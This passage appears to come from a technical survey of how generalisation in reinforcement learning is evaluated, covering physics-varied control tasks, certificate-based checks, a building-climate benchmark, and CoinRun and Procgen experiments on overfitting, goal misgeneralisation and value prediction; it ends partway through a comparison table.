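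An episode succeeds if the agent reaches a fixed goal, such as balancing the pole for 195 steps, getting the car up the hill within 110 steps or walking 20 metres. The reward for the two robots penalises energy use, so a heavier torso can change the reward of a robot that walks just as well. The 20-metre goal stays the same, which makes success rates easier to compare across parameter values than TAR. But a threshold discards information. In Mountain Car, where each step lowers the reward by 1, arriving after 111 steps instead of 110 hardly changes TAR but turns a success into a failure.

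### Did the plain algorithms generalise better?

Two of the algorithms, PPO and a simpler actor-critic method called A2C, have no special mechanism for generalisation. The other two, EPOpt and RL², run on top of them. EPOpt learns mainly from the worst-scoring tenth of its episodes, to make the policy robust. RL² gives a network with memory its own past actions and rewards so that it can infer the physics as it acts. Only the second of RL²'s two episodes in each test environment counted, which gave it an advantage and meant that its test was not strictly zero-shot.

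The table gives average success rates (%) over the six tasks for the main combinations. Feed-forward networks have no memory, and recurrent ones do.

| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
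| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. A2C had the best extrapolation score, but EPOpt with PPO had the best interpolation score and beat plain PPO on all three scores. Most of the other specialised agents did badly even in the default environment, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they generalise.

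EPOpt's lead over PPO has the same problem. Plain PPO with a feed-forward network scored 0 on Pendulum in the default environment. Without Pendulum, EPOpt's lead shrinks from 11 points to 2 in extrapolation and from 15 to 8 in interpolation, and nearly all of the remaining interpolation lead comes from Hopper.

The extrapolation score is also a poor test of the specialised methods, EPOpt and RL². They are meant to learn from variation, but two of the score's three parts, DR and DE, come from agents trained on version D, where the physics is fixed. RE alone would be a fairer comparison.

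Later work suggests that the recurrent agents failed largely because of how they were built. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) gave the actor and the critic separate memory networks and trained them with TD3. On Hopper, their agent matched the published score of EPOpt with PPO in interpolation and beat it in extrapolation. Training on stretches of 5 steps instead of 64 raised extrapolation success from 29.2 to 41.5 per cent.

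Plain training on varied physics can work when one way of moving suits both a lighter and a heavier robot. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built tasks where no single way of moving works in every setting. In some of them, a hidden switch reverses the effect of every motor command, so a policy without memory or knowledge of the switch must do badly in at least one switch position. Across their benchmark, a method that infers the physics from recent moves outscored plain training on varied physics by 58.1 per cent on average. They designed the benchmark around such changes, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary differences in weight or friction.

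Extreme physics isn't always harder. In Mountain Car, A2C with a feed-forward network scored 84.1 in interpolation and 89.7 in extrapolation. Packer and colleagues found that the extreme range contains many easy cases in which a strong push gets the car up the hill quickly. Agents trained and tested on the extreme range could serve as benchmarks here. The protocol includes them, but none of the three summary scores uses their results.

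The study didn't measure VEE. Measuring it would need care when the agent can't see the physics. Suppose a starting position is worth 60 with a light torso and 40 with a heavy one, but looks the same to the agent. The best single prediction is 50, which is always wrong by 10. The signed errors average out to 0 over the training range, but in a test with only heavy torsos the agent would overestimate by 10. An evaluator should therefore report VEE separately for different parameter values.

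### Two meanings of interpolation and extrapolation

In this protocol, the two terms refer to ranges of physical parameters. In the Amidar study, Witty and colleagues used one for states that the agent could have reached in training and the other for states that it could not. They class changes to the rules of movement as transfer learning, so neither of their terms covers a change such as making a robot heavier.

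| Test | By parameter range | By reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper trained on R, tested on R | Interpolation | Neither |
| Hopper trained on R, tested on E | Extrapolation | Neither |
| Amidar agent takes over from a person | Neither | Interpolation |
| Amidar board with one segment already filled | Neither | Extrapolation |

Interpolation scores from the two studies can't be compared, even if the robot's weight is treated as part of its state. An agent trained on R would then meet the whole range of weights in its ordinary starting states, so testing it on R would be repetition in Witty's terms.

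Studies that define interpolation by parameter range can still differ in difficulty. Packer and colleagues drew new physics for each of 15,000 training episodes. Benad and colleagues trained on 20 fixed settings and tested interpolation on 20 new ones from the same range, so their agent had much larger gaps to fill between training settings. They also reported a rescaled return, whereas Packer and colleagues reported a success rate.

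### Checking each step against a certificate

In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) check every state the agent passes through to try to find where a failed episode went wrong, which a success rate doesn't show. Their tasks come in sequences, and each task moves the start, the goal or both by a fixed distance. In one sequence, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The car agents train on the first 5 tasks and are tested on 15 new ones, while agents for two robot arms train on 4 and are tested on 6.

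The check relies on a *certificate*, a function that gives each state in each task a number measuring how far the agent still has to go. On a set of demonstration runs, it has to meet four conditions:

1. The number is at least 0 in every safe state.
2. It falls by more than a fixed amount at each step until the agent reaches the goal.
3. It is higher at the goal of one task than at the start of the next.
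4. It is below 0 in every unsafe state, such as a collision.

Suppose the number starts at 10 and has to fall by more than 0.5 at each step. After 20 steps it would be below 0, so the run must reach the goal before then. The run can't have hit the obstacle on the way, because the number would have been negative there. This proves that the demonstrations succeed, but guarantees nothing about a new agent in a new task.

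Subramanian and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate such a function, using successful runs and collisions generated by a planner. They ran each agent on the unseen tasks and measured the percentage of states that violated a condition. They tested standard algorithms, including PPO, and several designed to generalise. In all their experiments, agents with fewer violations solved more tasks. Most algorithms did badly when there was an obstacle, with violations above 90 per cent in some runs.

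They describe the correlation as strong but present it in bar charts, without a coefficient. Part of the correlation comes from how violations are counted, because every step after a collision counts as one. A car that crashes a third of the way through a 30-step episode gets a violation rate of at least about 67 per cent, whatever the certificate's values are. The tasks without obstacles are therefore better evidence.

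The certificate also has to generalise, because it is trained on the same early tasks as the agents and then applied to runs in unseen tasks. A violation may therefore be the certificate's error. Counting violations on the planner's own successful runs in those tasks would show how often this happens. The certificate may also penalise an agent that reaches the goal by a different route from the planner's.

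Part of the motivation was to avoid testing on many environments. To show that this is possible, an experiment would have to find that violations in a few tasks predict success in many others, but here both were measured on the unseen tasks.

An agent that correctly predicts its own failure has a VEE of 0, but its lack of progress would still raise the violation rate. The violation rate also works for agents that have no critic. Unlike TAR, it can identify the step at which a run stopped making progress, but it ignores how much reward the agent collected. It requires demonstrations and a clear definition of the goal and of unsafe states, which a game played for points may not have.

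### Heating and cooling thousands of buildings

Real applications often lack a single clear goal. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that control heating, ventilation and air conditioning in simulated buildings, where they must balance comfort against energy use. The researchers generated 1,000 buildings of each of six types, from houses to medium-sized offices, and set aside 10 per cent for testing, with each location represented in proportion.

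The benchmark has four kinds of test. The first changes the goal by varying the target temperature and whether energy use is penalised. The second changes the physics by varying the climate and the building's size and insulation. The third changes which equipment the agent controls, and the fourth moves the agent to another type of building. The last two go beyond the usual definition of a contextual Markov decision process, which keeps the set of actions fixed.

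At each five-minute step, the reward is:

reward = −(average squared temperature error) − w × (energy used / typical energy use)

Temperature errors are in degrees Celsius, and w sets the importance of saving energy. Typical energy use is the average for a conventional controller in the same type of building and climate. An agent's score is its return divided by that controller's return. Both returns are negative, so a score of 0.5 means the agent had half the controller's penalty, and any score below 1 means it did better than the controller. The ratio can exaggerate small differences where the controller is already good. An agent whose penalty is 20 larger than the controller's scores 3 if the controller's penalty is 10, but 1.2 if the controller's penalty is 100.

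In the main test of changed physics, Taboga and colleagues compared three kinds of PPO agent on 100 test houses. The first kind was trained on many other houses. The second was trained the same way but was also given facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction. The third, used as a benchmark, was a set of 100 specialists, each trained on one of the test houses. The specialists did best by a wide margin, and the general agents given facts about the houses beat those without them. All three kinds kept temperatures near the target in most houses, but both kinds of general agent failed badly in a few. The median score does not reflect those failures, which matter a great deal to the people in the houses.

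Benchmark agents were much less useful for other buildings. In eight retail stores with a constant target temperature and no energy cost, PPO agents trained on the test stores themselves had median scores of 2.42 in one season and 2.62 in the other, and none beat the conventional controller. In eight houses, the median was 0.09 in one season and 3.23 in the other. A general agent could beat the benchmark agent in a retail store and still do worse than the conventional controller. The controller is hard to beat on unseen buildings because the researchers tuned its settings on the test buildings.

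A single policy can also control several types of building. Taboga and colleagues trained a policy on retail stores, restaurants and two sizes of office, then tested it on 20 unseen buildings. It beat the conventional controller in some of them.

Raising the energy weight w to 5 led the agent in a small office to save energy by switching the system off, but hardly changed the temperatures in a medium-sized office. Two agents can thus have similar total rewards while one leaves people cold and the other wastes energy, so an evaluation should report temperature error and energy use separately.

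The study doesn't report VEE. VEE would miss late failures here, as it could in Amidar, because the standard PPO agents use a discount factor of 0.98. With five-minute steps, a penalty a day ahead counts for 0.3 per cent of an immediate one, but episodes in the test on houses last 90 days.

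## Training levels against unseen levels (CoinRun and Procgen)

In the control tasks, someone had to choose every range of weights and frictions. A level generator, which builds each level from a random seed, supplies variety with much less effort. Because the training and test levels come from the same distribution, they are equally hard on average, so a lower score on unseen levels is a sign of overfitting. The earlier experiments needed benchmark agents, human players or other agents' runs to rule out the possibility that the test was harder.

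### How many levels does CoinRun take?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the platform game CoinRun for this purpose. The player starts at the far left of the level and has to reach a single coin at the far right without touching any obstacles, some of which move. The episode ends when the player gets the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. The coin is the only reward, so TAR from the start of a level is the success rate times the value of the coin.

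The researchers trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited supply, where almost every episode used a new level. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets and measured success over 10,000 episodes. They also compared two networks, a small one designed for Atari and the larger one used in IMPALA. The table gives success rates (%) for some training-set sizes.

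| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

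When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but failed a third of the unseen ones. The larger network's gap in success rate between training and unseen levels fell below 1 percentage point at 8,000 training levels and had practically closed at 16,000, where the smaller network's gap was still 1.7 points. The smaller network's gap had narrowed by 31 points since 100 levels, but 10 of those points came from doing worse on the training levels, probably because it could not memorise so many.

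Agents had many chances to memorise the training levels. The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, gives an average episode length of 100 steps, so training lasted about 2.6 million episodes. An agent with 100 levels would play each one about 26,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels would play each about 160 times. The post estimates "thousands to millions" of visits per level, which is too high for these figures.

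The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a second game, RandomMazes, the agent must find a maze's exit while seeing only the squares around it. The larger network with added memory still had a gap of 12 points when trained on 16,000 mazes, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting when training on only 500 CoinRun levels. Standard methods from supervised learning helped, including penalising large network weights and covering parts of the image with random coloured patches. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more, but the agents with added randomness trained for twice as long. Random openings had a similar benefit in Amidar. However, randomness does not reliably prevent overfitting, and they cite earlier work on mazes in which sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent memorisation.

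### Procgen and its two protocols

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen. These include a revised CoinRun; Maze, where a mouse looks for cheese; StarPilot, a space shooter; and Heist, where the player collects coloured keys to reach a gem. All 16 use the same image size and the same 15 actions. The seed controls features such as the layout, the artwork, and the positions and timing of enemies.

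| | Easy protocol | Hard protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| Computing time per game, on one graphics processor | About 3 hours | About 24 hours |
| Test levels | Full range of easy levels | Full range of hard levels |

Procgen's standard test uses 500 training levels because generalisation starts to appear at around that number. Closing the gap between training and unseen performance took as many as 10,000 training levels. The test therefore measures how well a method generalises from too few levels, and a method that does badly on it might do well with more.

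In another experiment, to imitate Atari, they gave agents the same levels in the same order in every episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But when the researchers shuffled the order and drew new levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that carried over. This supports the suspicion from Amidar that a rising score in a fixed game can be mostly memorisation.

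Scores in the 16 games have different ranges, so Procgen rescales them before averaging:

normalised score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R is the agent's average return. R_min is the return of an agent trained with the screen blanked out, and R_max is the highest possible or practical return. In easy Maze, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10. A return of 5.5 is just over half of R_max, but its normalised score is only 0.1 because an agent that sees nothing already earns 5.

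### Why the gap and the test reward rank methods differently

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares its method, IDAAC, with several others under the easy protocol. IDAAC uses separate networks to choose actions and predict values. Scores are given as percentages of PPO's. PPG, a method designed to learn from less experience, scored higher than IDAAC on training levels (144.5% against 132.2%) but lower on test levels (152.2% against 163.7%).

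Subtracting the test percentage from the training percentage does not give a generalisation gap, because the two have different baselines. The training percentage is relative to PPO's training score, and the test percentage is relative to PPO's test score, which is lower. For IDAAC the difference is −31.5. If that were a real gap, IDAAC would have played better on levels it had never seen. Suppose PPO earns 10 on training levels and 5 on test levels, and a new method earns 12 and 9. The percentages are 120 and 180, and their difference is −60, but the new method's real gap is 3.

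The gap between training and unseen levels is valid only if both are scored on the same scale. Raileanu and Fergus published average returns for each game, so the normalised scores can be calculated with Procgen's constants. The last three columns of the table come from this calculation, multiplied by 100, and not from the paper. UCB-DrAC is a method that alters the images during training.

| Method | Training, % of PPO | Test, % of PPO | Training, normalised | Test, normalised | Gap, normalised |
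|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 52.4 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 55.7 | 39.3 | 16.4 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 73.9 | 44.9 | 29.0 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 63.2 | 50.5 | 12.7 |

PPG has the largest gap of the four but the second-best test score. Someone who chose by the gap would pick plain PPO over PPG and score 14 points lower on new levels. Subtracting the percentages would also rank them in the wrong order, with −7.7 for PPG and 0 for PPO.

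In Maze, PPO scored 9.1 on training levels and 5.5 on test levels, while IDAAC scored 6.4 and 5.6. IDAAC's gap was smaller (0.8 against 3.6) almost entirely because it scored lower on training levels. In StarPilot, IDAAC had a smaller gap than PPG (1.6 against 2.4) but scored 10 points lower on test levels.

An agent that fails everywhere has a gap of about 0, like the cart that moves at random, and Cobbe and colleagues found that some of the small gaps in their own results came from poor play on both sets of levels. The test score therefore belongs next to the score of the blind agent, which can't see the screen. In Heist, for example, the blind agent earns 3.5, and none of the seven methods that Raileanu and Fergus list by game scored higher on unseen levels.

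One of those seven, PLR, can't go in the table. Its training returns on individual games average about 71 per cent of PPO's, but the paper's summary gives 106.7 per cent, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

### Recent results and protocols

Researchers still use Procgen, often with other kinds of training. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents inside a learned simulation of each game. On unseen levels of seven games, these agents earned more reward than agents trained on recorded play by existing methods. The largest gains over a version of the method with fixed-length imagined episodes were 56 per cent in Jumper and 38 per cent in Maze. Such percentages are hard to interpret without the blind agent's score. In easy Maze, where the blind agent scores 5, a rise from 5.5 to 6 increases raw return by 9 per cent but doubles the normalised score.

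*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) shows that agents trained by imitation instead of reward can also overfit to their training levels. The researchers recorded 4,000 runs, 20 on each of 200 levels, for Maze and Heist. A network that copied ordinary experts overfitted, and its score on unseen levels fell as training went on. A network that copied experts who had part of the task information hidden from them kept improving on unseen levels.

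The protocols also vary. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on 200 easy levels and tests only on seeds outside that set. This hardly differs from the standard test, which draws on the full range of levels, because 200 levels are a tiny share of that range. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains CoinRun agents on 20 levels for 150,000 steps and tests them on 500 unseen ones. Its scores aren't comparable with results from the standard protocol, which allows over 160 times as many steps.

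*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also uses 200 levels, half easy and half hard, but it reports final returns on those same training levels. That suits a study of how well agents learn. The paper calls some of these figures test returns, but they aren't comparable with Raileanu and Fergus's test scores, which come from levels the agents hadn't trained on.

In the same study, agents always take their most probable action during evaluation, whereas PPO normally samples actions from its probabilities. The difference can matter when, for example, an agent faces a wall and gives "right" a probability of 60 per cent. It will push against the wall forever if it always takes the most probable action, but will soon try something else if it samples. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) is about such details, including the action rule and the missing score of random play.

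### A coin in the wrong place

Every ordinary CoinRun level has its coin at the right-hand end, so testing on unseen ordinary levels can't show whether an agent has learned to get the coin or just to run right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

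Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the changed environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training and found that the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent, used to show how often a player would get the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The study suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect better dodging.

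Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could find them anywhere. Agents needed more variety in Maze, where those that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Agents trained with the cheese in a larger region still relied on location unless that region was quite large.

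*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses the choice of training objective instead. The approach minimises the largest *regret* over the possible levels, where regret is the best attainable reward minus the reward the agent gets. The paper argues that maximising the worst-case reward would not be enough. If one level is impossible, every policy earns 0 there, so the worst-case reward is 0 whatever the agent does elsewhere. The regret on that level is also 0, so the largest regret still depends on the levels where the agent could have done better.

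Some of the other results in Langosco and colleagues' paper are harder to call failures. In one maze, the reward was a yellow line during training, and in the test the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so no agent could have known which was right.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition depends on whether a run looks more like the work of a policy that pursues some goal or of an arbitrary rule that maps observations to actions. They tested it on scripted runs in a small grid. A run straight to the goal's old location had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, while a run that wandered from an unfamiliar start had 6.7 per cent. The method separates the two kinds of failure in this setting, but they acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes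 intractable in larger environments.

### Different targets for the actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues then compared the CoinRun agent's critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had apparently learned to value the end wall.

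To test whether the actor had also learned to value the end wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. If the actor valued the wall, the agent should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, even though the critic's prediction in a typical episode peaked just before the wall. The researchers conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

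This is good evidence that the two disagree, but "goal" may be too strong a word for what the actor learned. In training, the episode ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so it had no practice on the other side. Going right had been the correct action almost everywhere, and the actor may have kept taking its most common action in an unfamiliar place.

TAR would show that moving the coin lowers the reward, but not why. An agent that aims for the coin but dies in 41 per cent of levels has the same TAR as one that runs past the coin in 41 per cent of levels. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to count deaths, coins collected and arrivals at the end of the level separately.

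VEE would help only if measured in the right states. The coin is worth 10 points, and the discount factor was 0.999. Suppose both agents take 100 steps to get the coin when they succeed, and both critics predict about 8.9 at the start, as they might for ordinary levels with a 98 per cent success rate. The true value is now about 5.3, so both have a VEE of about +3.6. At the end wall, once the agent has missed the coin and will not turn back, the true value is 0. A critic that still predicts nearly 10 there has a VEE of nearly +10, which shows that it associates the wall with reward. The researchers rescaled rewards during training, so an evaluator would first have to convert the critic's output back into points.

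Even then, VEE would measure the critic's error, not the actor's goal. Only a change like the permeable wall shows what the actor does when going to the wall and going right are no longer the same behaviour.

### For and against purely generated benchmarks

Testing on held-out seeds would not have revealed any of this, because the generator varies the platforms, enemies and artwork but never which side the coin is on. With 100,000 training levels, the gap between an agent's performance on familiar levels and on new ordinary ones should be close to 0.

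Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks in which a seed controls everything limit the precision of research. If an agent fails on seed 4,071, the cause may be a wider pit, a new background, a faster enemy or a combination of them. The evaluator can't find out by changing only the background, or use seeds to design a test of extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks combine generated content with factors the experimenter can control.

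Generated levels are most useful when the alternative is a small set made by hand. Cobbe and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, based on Sonic the Hedgehog, had so few training levels that agents struggled to generalise and progress was hard to measure. A generator can produce enough levels to show that a generalisation gap closes at 16,000, more than anyone would design by hand. It also varies things that the experimenter might not think to vary. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which describes a competition held on Procgen, adds that averaging over many different games gives a high-quality measure for judging algorithms.

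An average over thousands of seeds works well for ranking two algorithms by their reward on new levels, but explaining why an agent fails requires control over single factors. The moved-coin experiment combined these approaches. Seeds still generated the platforms and enemies, so the agent had to learn real skills, while Langosco and colleagues controlled the coin's position and could trace the change in behaviour to it.

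## When better generalisation goes with worse value prediction (Procgen)

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun and found that the agent's actor and critic had learned different things. Raileanu and Fergus argue that games with many levels encourage such differences because predicting a value requires more information than choosing an action, which they call the *policy-value representation asymmetry*. If they are right, one agent can generalise better than another while predicting value less accurately. Witty and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in Amidar, where value error rose as reward fell.

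### One correct action, two correct values

Raileanu and Fergus give an example from Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to its right. They compare two levels whose opening screens show the same platform and bombs against different backgrounds. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Moving right is correct in both, but the opening screens have different values, about 9.76 and 9.51 with the training discount factor of 0.999.

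The agent can't see the end of either level. If it ignores the backgrounds, it can't tell which level it is in, much as an agent may be unable to tell a light torso from a heavy one. Its best single prediction is then the average, here 9.64, which is off by about 0.13 for each level. The agent can't avoid this error without more information, but it can still finish both levels perfectly.

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* gives the general rule that a critic minimising squared error learns the average value of all the levels consistent with its input, and its remaining mean squared error is the variance of those values. In the Ninja example the variance is only about 0.016, because the agent succeeds in both levels and the discount is mild. If the agent always died in the second level, the two values would be 9.76 and 0, and the best single prediction would be 4.88, which is off by 4.88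 in both levels.

In training, the critic can avoid this error by learning that a black background means a short level and a blue one a long level. It can then predict 9.76 and 9.51 exactly, although the background has no effect on the distance to the goal. PPO agents for Procgen usually have one network for both actor and critic, so the actor can also use the features that help the critic recognise a level. The actor may then learn responses to particular backgrounds that fail in new levels.

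### Test score and value loss rise together

To test this, Raileanu and Fergus trained six PPO agents on each Procgen game for 25 million steps each, using 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels respectively. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on unseen levels but also had a higher value loss at the end of training. In a single environment, though, a lower value loss usually goes with better performance.

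Raileanu and Fergus also compared the agents' value predictions for the opening screens of 200 levels that every agent had trained on. The predictions generally varied less from level to level when the agent had trained on more levels. During one Ninja level, the predictions of the agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line as it approached the goal, as the true value does, while those of the agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. A single screen doesn't show how many steps remain, so the first agent had probably memorised the level. These predictions are more direct evidence of memorisation than the value loss, although the researchers chose three games where the effect on opening screens was especially clear.

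### Separate networks for acting and predicting

To fix this, they give the actor and the critic separate networks, so that the critic can memorise levels without affecting the actor's features. They argue that the split is not enough by itself, because the actor's training signal is too sparse and noisy for a network to learn to interpret images from it. They therefore also train the actor's network to predict advantages.

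Advantages depend much less on the length of the level than values do. In Ninja, standing still for one step delays the reward by one step, which reduces its value by 0.1 per cent. This reduction is 0.0098 in the short level and 0.0095 in the long one, a difference of about 0.0003, whereas the values of the two opening screens differ by 0.25.

Raileanu and Fergus call this method DAAC. IDAAC adds a small network that predicts which of two observations from the same episode came first, and trains the actor's features to make that prediction impossible. This removes information about how much of the level remains. On unseen levels, adding this network raised the average score only from 162.3 to 163.7 per cent of PPO's.

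Another version had a separate critic, but its actor network predicted values instead of advantages. It did worse than DAAC on unseen levels in most games, so a better critic alone doesn't explain DAAC's gain. A single network that predicted both values and advantages also did worse.

Raileanu and Fergus conclude that DAAC combines good generalisation with accurate values, but their evidence for accuracy is weaker than their evidence for generalisation. In their plots for single levels of four games, the critic's predictions rise almost linearly, as they should. But predictions that were always 3 points too high would also rise linearly, and the paper gives no average error.

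### Value loss is not value estimation error

The experiment with six agents has a similar gap, because it measures value loss on training levels and the test score on unseen ones. To see why this matters, suppose in the Ninja example that half the unseen levels are short and half are long, and that the background doesn't indicate which. One critic has memorised the backgrounds of the two training levels, while another predicts 9.64 for every opening screen.

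| Critic | Average squared error, training levels | Average squared error, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised the backgrounds | 0 | 0.031 |
| Always predicts 9.64 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

On unseen levels, the first critic is right half the time and wrong by 0.25 the other half, so its squared error is twice the second critic's, even though its training error was 0. An agent's value loss can therefore rise with the number of training levels while its VEE on unseen levels falls. Raileanu and Fergus's result shows worse value prediction only on the training levels.

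The number of levels also affects both measurements directly. In 25 million steps, an agent gets 125,000 steps of practice per level if there are 200 levels, but only 2,500 if there are 10,000. Less practice makes each level harder to memorise, which raises the value loss, and more variety improves the test score. Both could happen even if the critic had no influence on the actor.

Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* by keeping the number of levels at 200 and varying how often PPO practised on each one. They measured how much information the last layer shared by actor and critic contained about which level the agent was in. Agents with more of this information had larger generalisation gaps and lower value losses, so the association between low value loss and overfitting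 doesn't depend entirely on the number of levels.

In *DRED*, the later version of this work, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) report that a simple classifier could identify the current level from that layer 49 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent by guessing. They explain that the value of a state in one level is its average value across levels plus a part specific to that level. To bring the value loss to 0, the critic has to learn the specific part, which requires identifying the level. When the agent trained more on levels with a high value loss, it spent less time on levels it had already memorised, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 35 per cent.

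These correlations pool 16 games that differ in many ways, and they concern the gap rather than the test score. The gap can shrink even when test scores are poor. When the researchers favoured levels that were hard to identify, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19 per cent and the gap shrank the most, but the agents learned so much less in training that their test scores were the worst of any method compared.

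*DRED* also uses a mathematical limit on the gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, I is the information that the policy's outputs carry about the level, and D is twice the largest possible value, which is 20 in Ninja. If the agent's actions identify every level perfectly, I is the natural logarithm of n, and the limit is 4.6 points for 200 levels and 0.9 for 10,000. Training on more levels therefore lowers the limit on the gap even for an agent that recognises all of them, which is another reason not to attribute the better test scores to the higher value loss.

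### Does value information harm the actor?

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested the asymmetry more directly in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on Procgen, both with one network shared by the actor and critic and with a separate network for each, and measured how much information about the level the features held. As expected from Raileanu and Fergus's argument, the separate actor's features held 20 per cent less than the shared features, and the separate critic's held 35 per cent more.

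The split also improved PPO's scores in both training and test levels without advantage prediction. Raileanu and Fergus had expected such a simple split to fail, citing earlier experiments in which it did. Differences in implementation may explain the conflicting results. The separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so network size does not explain the improvement.

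PPG is harder to reconcile with the idea that learning values harms the actor, because it trains the actor's network to predict values, despite having a separate critic, and still generalises much better than PPO. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to PPG training the actor's network on values from many rounds of play at once, so that each batch covers varied situations. In their experiments, extra training on values mainly increased the actor's information about individual levels, and performance improved only when the batches were large and diverse. They conclude that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels, whether it concerns values or something else.

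### Restraining the critic

Moon, Lee and Song (2022) argue in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a critic trained on more levels, with the same total amount of practice, memorises more because it sees less of each level. Their evidence comes from a measure called *stiffness*, which compares the change to the network that would reduce the critic's error in one state with the change that would reduce it in another. Stiffness is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When they trained PPG agents on 1 to 200 levels, stiffness fell in most games as the number of levels rose.

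Stiffness may also be low without memorisation. Suppose a critic predicts 9.64 for both Ninja screens because it ignores the backgrounds. To reduce its error, it must raise the prediction for the first screen and lower it for the second, so the stiffness is −1 even though the critic has memorised nothing. Some of the fall in stiffness may therefore be due to levels that look alike but have different values.

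Moon and colleagues tried two simple ways of restraining PPG's critic: lowering its discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, and penalising large predictions. Each method raised both the training and test scores by 10 percentage points, on a scale where PPO scores 100.

These restraints make predictions too low by design. At a discount factor of 0.995, the opening screen of the longer Ninja level has a value of 7.78 instead of 9.51. The penalty that worked best lowers the ideal prediction by about 5 per cent. The critics were still biased at the end of training, so Moon and colleagues looked for a restraint that would weaken as training went on.

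Their method, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), updates the critic less often than the actor but with more data each time. It trains the actor for 32 rounds while holding the critic's predictions roughly constant, then trains the critic on the data from all 32 rounds while holding the policy roughly constant. Because the critic lags behind an improving policy, it tends to underestimate values at first. The table gives scores on unseen levels as percentages of PPO's scores in the same study.

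| Method | Design | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
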